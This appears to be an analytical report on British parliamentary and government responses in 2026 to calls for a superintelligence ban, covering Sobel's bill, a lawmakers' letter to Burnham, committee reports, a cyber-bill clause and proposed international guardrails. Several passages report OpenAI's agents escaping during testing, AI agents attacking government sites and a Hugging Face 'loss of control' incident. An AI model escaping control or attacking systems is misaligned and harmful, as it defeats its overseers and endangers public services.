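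Another MP could take over the bill, since ControlAI's text is public and other MPs have supported related proposals. Passing it would take far more supporters. If opponents prolong a Friday debate to use up the time, supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. ControlAI's list in May had 44 MPs, all of whom had signed a call for regulation.

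## September to December 2026: the letter to the prime minister and the government's answer

Ministers can give a private member's bill government time so that it does not have to wait for a debate on a Friday, as they did for the bills that legalised abortion and sex between men in 1967. On 11 September 2026, three days after Sobel presented his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham to ask for his support.

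### The demands and the signatories

The signatories asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement by building "a coalition of the willing" (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Such a coalition is easier to achieve than a treaty that every country joins, but it might well leave out the US and China, whose companies make most of the leading models.

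The letter's signatories were asking for a prohibition, which the campaign statement does not call for. But the bill's text had not been printed, so they were endorsing only its purpose and could later object to ControlAI's definition of superintelligence or to life sentences for researchers.

Fifteen of the signatories had been government ministers. The best-known signatories were John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Baroness Foster, Lord Butler and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat peer. Stan lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians "among others". The SNP takes no seats in the Lords, so at least one of its nine MPs signed. It is unclear how many of the 70 were MPs, the only signatories who could vote on the bill at second reading.

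### How many signed both texts

At least three of the best-known signatories (Butler, Goldsmith and McDonnell) had also signed the campaign statement. The full overlap is uncertain, but the totals limit its possible size.

The statement, which called for binding regulation, had 125 signatories in May. Of these, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and four lost their seats in the Lords in April, which leaves about 89 at Westminster. The letter, which called for a ban, came only from MPs and peers. If it had 70 signatories, at least 19 of the 89 did not sign it. That number rises by one for each person who signed the letter but not the statement.

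Those 19 or more did not necessarily oppose a ban. ControlAI may not have asked all of them. It published its draft bill on 7 September and the letter is dated 11 September, so anyone who waited to read the draft had four days to sign, while some MPs were dealing with a new government. Anyone who had joined that government could not sign. Others may want a ban but think this bill is a bad one.

The letter's signatories may not simply be the more radical part of the statement's list. If many of the names were new, they need not be the campaign's keenest supporters either. A Conservative who dislikes licences and inspectors might still agree to ban a single technology that does not exist yet, since the ban would cost most businesses nothing.

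The letter shows that support for a ban had grown, or at least become more public. In the two Lords debates in January, at most seven peers argued for a moratorium or prohibition. By September, ten times as many MPs and peers, about 5% of the two Houses, had signed the letter calling for one.

### The government's refusal

The government had already answered the first request. On 8 September, the day Sobel presented his bill, it said a ban was not the "right approach" and that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo reported. Its position did not change after the letter came out.

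Kanishka Narayan gave fuller reasons at the Labour Party conference a few weeks later. Burnham had promoted him over the summer to minister for AI, with a place at the Cabinet table. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported his claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Narayan said that Britain did not have the energy or data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

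The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. One that copies material without permission risks being sued by the owners, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime. The closest to a test case was Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, whose image generator Getty accused of copying its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. So copyright law may well persuade companies to train their models in other countries, but that would not stop them from building the models.

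Narayan's point about infrastructure was stronger, although the government wants companies to build more data centres. But ControlAI's draft also covers research, and a researcher in London can improve a model that runs on computers in Texas. If Narayan was right that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain, a ban would do the country very little harm, so his argument shows at most that the bill was unnecessary.

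Ministers could have made a better argument, that a ban in one country cannot protect that country from systems built elsewhere. Mondaq made a similar point about emergency shutdown powers, which the government had also rejected by then. That argument supports the letter's second request, for an international agreement, and Burnham was more receptive to that request. He told the same conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and develop a "new global code" for it. A code is looser than the treaty the signatories wanted, and he did not say it would forbid anything.

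### Two other calls in September

Former minister Darren Jones addressed his open letter that month to Burnham, UN secretary-general António Guterres and OECD head Mathias Cormann. Responding to AI researchers' warnings about extinction, Jones said he did not need to decide whether they pointed to "the end of humanity" or were marketing hype, because governments had to step in either way.

Jones also wanted a treaty, but AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him as asking for one on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which he said was "not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour". He wants countries to agree on how to build superintelligence safely, whereas Sobel's supporters want nobody to build it. Sobel's bill would also create offences in British law whether or not a treaty followed. A Cabinet Office spokesperson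 replied that Britain had the best-funded institute of its kind in the world.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel now chaired in place of Lord Alton, published its report on 14 September. The committee wanted a general AI law covering everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying AI, with stricter duties for riskier systems. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice and penalise companies that broke the rules, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Sobel had suggested in LabourList the previous December that AISI could become the regulator.

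The committee wanted to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, such as subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data, and to consult the public about the list. This is close to the EU's approach, and neither list limits how capable a system may be. A company could build superintelligence under the committee's law if it did its due diligence and avoided the forbidden uses.

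The regulator might still block a system. The committee complained that no regulator can stop the release of a system that poses unacceptable risks, and it wanted companies to prevent such risks during development. A strict regulator could decide that a system nobody could control threatened the right to life. But it would judge one system at a time, and the company would have a chance to show that the regulator was wrong, which it would not have under ControlAI's draft.

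Sobel chaired the committee, but its report did not propose his ban. This is at most weak evidence against the ban, because committees report on what their members agree on and on the subject they set out to study, which here was human rights in general. Sobel was therefore behind both the bill and the most detailed alternative to it that September.

### The narrower measures

Other MPs had been pressing ministers about the summer's attacks. On 4 September the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By early October, AI agents had also reportedly probed or attacked government sites in Australia, the US and Canada.

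AISI was also losing access to new models. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to it before release, according to Mondaq, and the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US. This supports the campaigners' complaint about voluntary testing better than any evidence they had in January, when Baroness Lloyd could point to more than 30 tested models. But a British law would not have solved the whole problem, because American companies could hardly obey it if their own government had told them not to.

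In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan announced that access had resumed and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. He also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks and to get serious incidents and near misses reported. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said. He advised AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was not a binding rule.

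Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent more of them. The details were to follow in regulations after a consultation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

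People disagreed about how much the new clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish companies that refused. She argued that if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law. She feared that companies would delay releases in Britain as a result, and cited research that found they had already delayed or withheld 7% of models there and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

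After MPs debated the clause in late November, Miller made the opposite complaint in *Cyber security*. He said the clause let the government gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and the minister said he might have to write to her.

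Both writers had reasons to exaggerate, since Smith was opposing the clause and Miller's company monitors AI agents. Miller's account fits the government's own description better, but Smith may be right about what ministers could do later, since much depends on the regulations. If she is, the clause would go some way towards the binding rules in the campaign statement, at least for developers whose models essential services use. If Miller is right, the government would mostly use it to learn what had gone wrong afterwards. The clause would not stop a company from developing superintelligence under either interpretation.

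### The Business Committee's report

The Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade began its own inquiry on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told it that they had left over safety concerns, and it then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour chair, said that companies could not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

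The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI. For example, nobody in government has a legal right to examine a model before release, make a company report an incident or halt a deployment. The committee recommended new laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention during its G20 presidency.

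The committee was still proposing regulation rather than prohibition. It wanted to make it a crime to misuse a model for harm, while ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to build certain models. It also wanted controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release, which went further than the EU does. Its eleven members come from three parties, and only one, Chris Bloore, had added his name to Sobel's shutdown clause. So by November, MPs who had never joined Sobel's efforts were asking for the binding rules that the campaign statement calls for. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, which would mean January 2027.

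### Burnham's evidence on 30 November

The Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other committees, questions the prime minister a few times a year. Burnham appeared before it for the first time on Monday 30 November. On Saturday 28 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, said a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline. Burnham spoke the same day to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On Sunday 29 November, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter.

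The letter's signatories told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They wrote that companies were automating more of their research without reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both passages. The signatories also cited the companies' own figures on how much research AI was doing, including Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its work.

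Burnham read parts of the letter aloud. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). Burnham told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". Ministers had answered such warnings calmly in January, but the prime minister was now saying that AI might soon build itself without human control.

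He wanted countries to agree on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out that afternoon:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong, and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

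These would form the "Manchester Compact", which Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree to at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). AISI is to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The US could block the compact, because it is a member of the G20, which works by consensus. The Associated Press (2026) contrasted Burnham's position with that of Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

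At home, Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees can make decisions that bind the whole government, so this one could agree to an AI bill, but it doesn't have to. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced models and for cyber defences, and Burnham ordered reviews of the DWP attack and of every department's security. The only legislation he promised to pass was the cyber bill, with a further amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. Over the next few days, the government did not promise an AI bill. On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks. A new law could be a long way off, because Mondaq did not expect another King's Speech, in which a government announces its bills, before late 2027.

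| Call | What it would mean | Could a company still build superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| September letter | Sobel's ban, and an international agreement through the G20 | No |
| Jones | A treaty on safe development | Yes, if it followed the treaty's rules |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A general AI law, one regulator, bans on certain uses | Yes, unless the regulator found the risk unacceptable |
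| Business Committee | Laws on testing, reporting and halting deployment, and a duty to prevent harm | Yes, if it met the duty |
| Burnham | Four international guardrails | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the first guardrail can be read strictly or loosely. AISI's officials say no method exists for making a model reliably do what its developers intend. If they are right and countries took the guardrail literally, no company could meet it, and development of more powerful systems would stop until the science improved, which is close to what the September signatories wanted. Burnham almost certainly did not mean this. He was asking companies to be open and to let AISI evaluate their models, and he did not say what would happen to a company that could not show it was in control. A company could probably satisfy a looser version by keeping a person in charge of an off switch.

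### What moved the government

The Prime Minister's Office attributed Burnham's view that AI might soon improve itself to his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies "over recent days". He said the DWP attack showed why Britain needed better protection at home. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and credited Narayan with improving everyone's understanding. The statement from his office does not mention the September letter or Sobel's bill. The omission is only weak evidence that they had no effect, since prime ministers rarely credit a petition they have turned down.

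Most commentators pointed to the last weekend in November. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it had taken the DWP attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The Financial Times noted that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July.

The dates only partly fit this. Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 about two months earlier, and ministers had tabled their clause on AI agents in October, so neither can have resulted from the attack and the letter in late November. Those events more likely explain his tone, his decision to take charge himself and the reviews of departments' security. Even there, the letter may have been less of a shock than it looked. Burnham's office sent out extracts of his speech in advance (Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge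 risks’ of frontier AI* (2026)), and he asked AISI to publish the letter that same afternoon. The letter may have set down for the public what AISI had been telling him for some time.

The DWP attack is also a poor argument for limits on superintelligence. Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not yet identified them. Nobody suggested that an AI system had escaped anyone's control. Earlier that month the National Cyber Security Centre had warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its infrastructure within two years, and that China was the country best equipped to carry one out. Better defences are the natural response to such a threat, and a ban on superintelligence would not have prevented the DWP attack.

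The July attacks are a likelier explanation for the October clause. The Hugging Face incident was a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and Miller says it is widely seen as the reason for the clause. But ministers already knew about the incident on 8 September, when they refused to back the ban. The attacks seem to have persuaded them to act on escaped agents, but not to make more capable systems illegal.

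The AI companies' warnings probably shaped the guardrails more than anything the campaigners wrote. In a November essay, Amodei suggested that AI laws should require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, and include ways to manage the pace of development. The second and third guardrails look much like the first part of that list and nothing like ControlAI's draft, though Burnham left out the part about pace. The companies' influence is an inference from the texts, supported by the fact that the two men had spoken two days earlier. AISI, which had been testing models for three years, could easily have arrived at the same ideas alone.

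Burnham would probably have moved some way without the campaign, because leaders in several places were reacting to the same attacks and the same warnings from the companies. Ursula von der Leyen backed a slowdown five days after the letter, with no comparable list of MEPs pressing her. Mark Carney was proposing his technology stability board, though the Canadian list was much shorter than the British one. The campaign's best claim to have influenced Burnham is the G20. Its signatories asked him to use the presidency for an agreement on superintelligence, and within four weeks he had promised a global code on AI. But Britain was going to hold the presidency anyway, and he would not have needed 70 parliamentarians to suggest AI as a theme.

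Its influence on the cyber bill is more plausible. Sobel, Clement-Jones and Kidron had all proposed AI clauses for that bill before ministers wrote theirs. The government has no majority in the Lords, and governments often offer a milder clause when peers might otherwise win a vote on a tougher one. Ministers have not given this as their reason, and the summer's attacks would explain the clause nearly as well.
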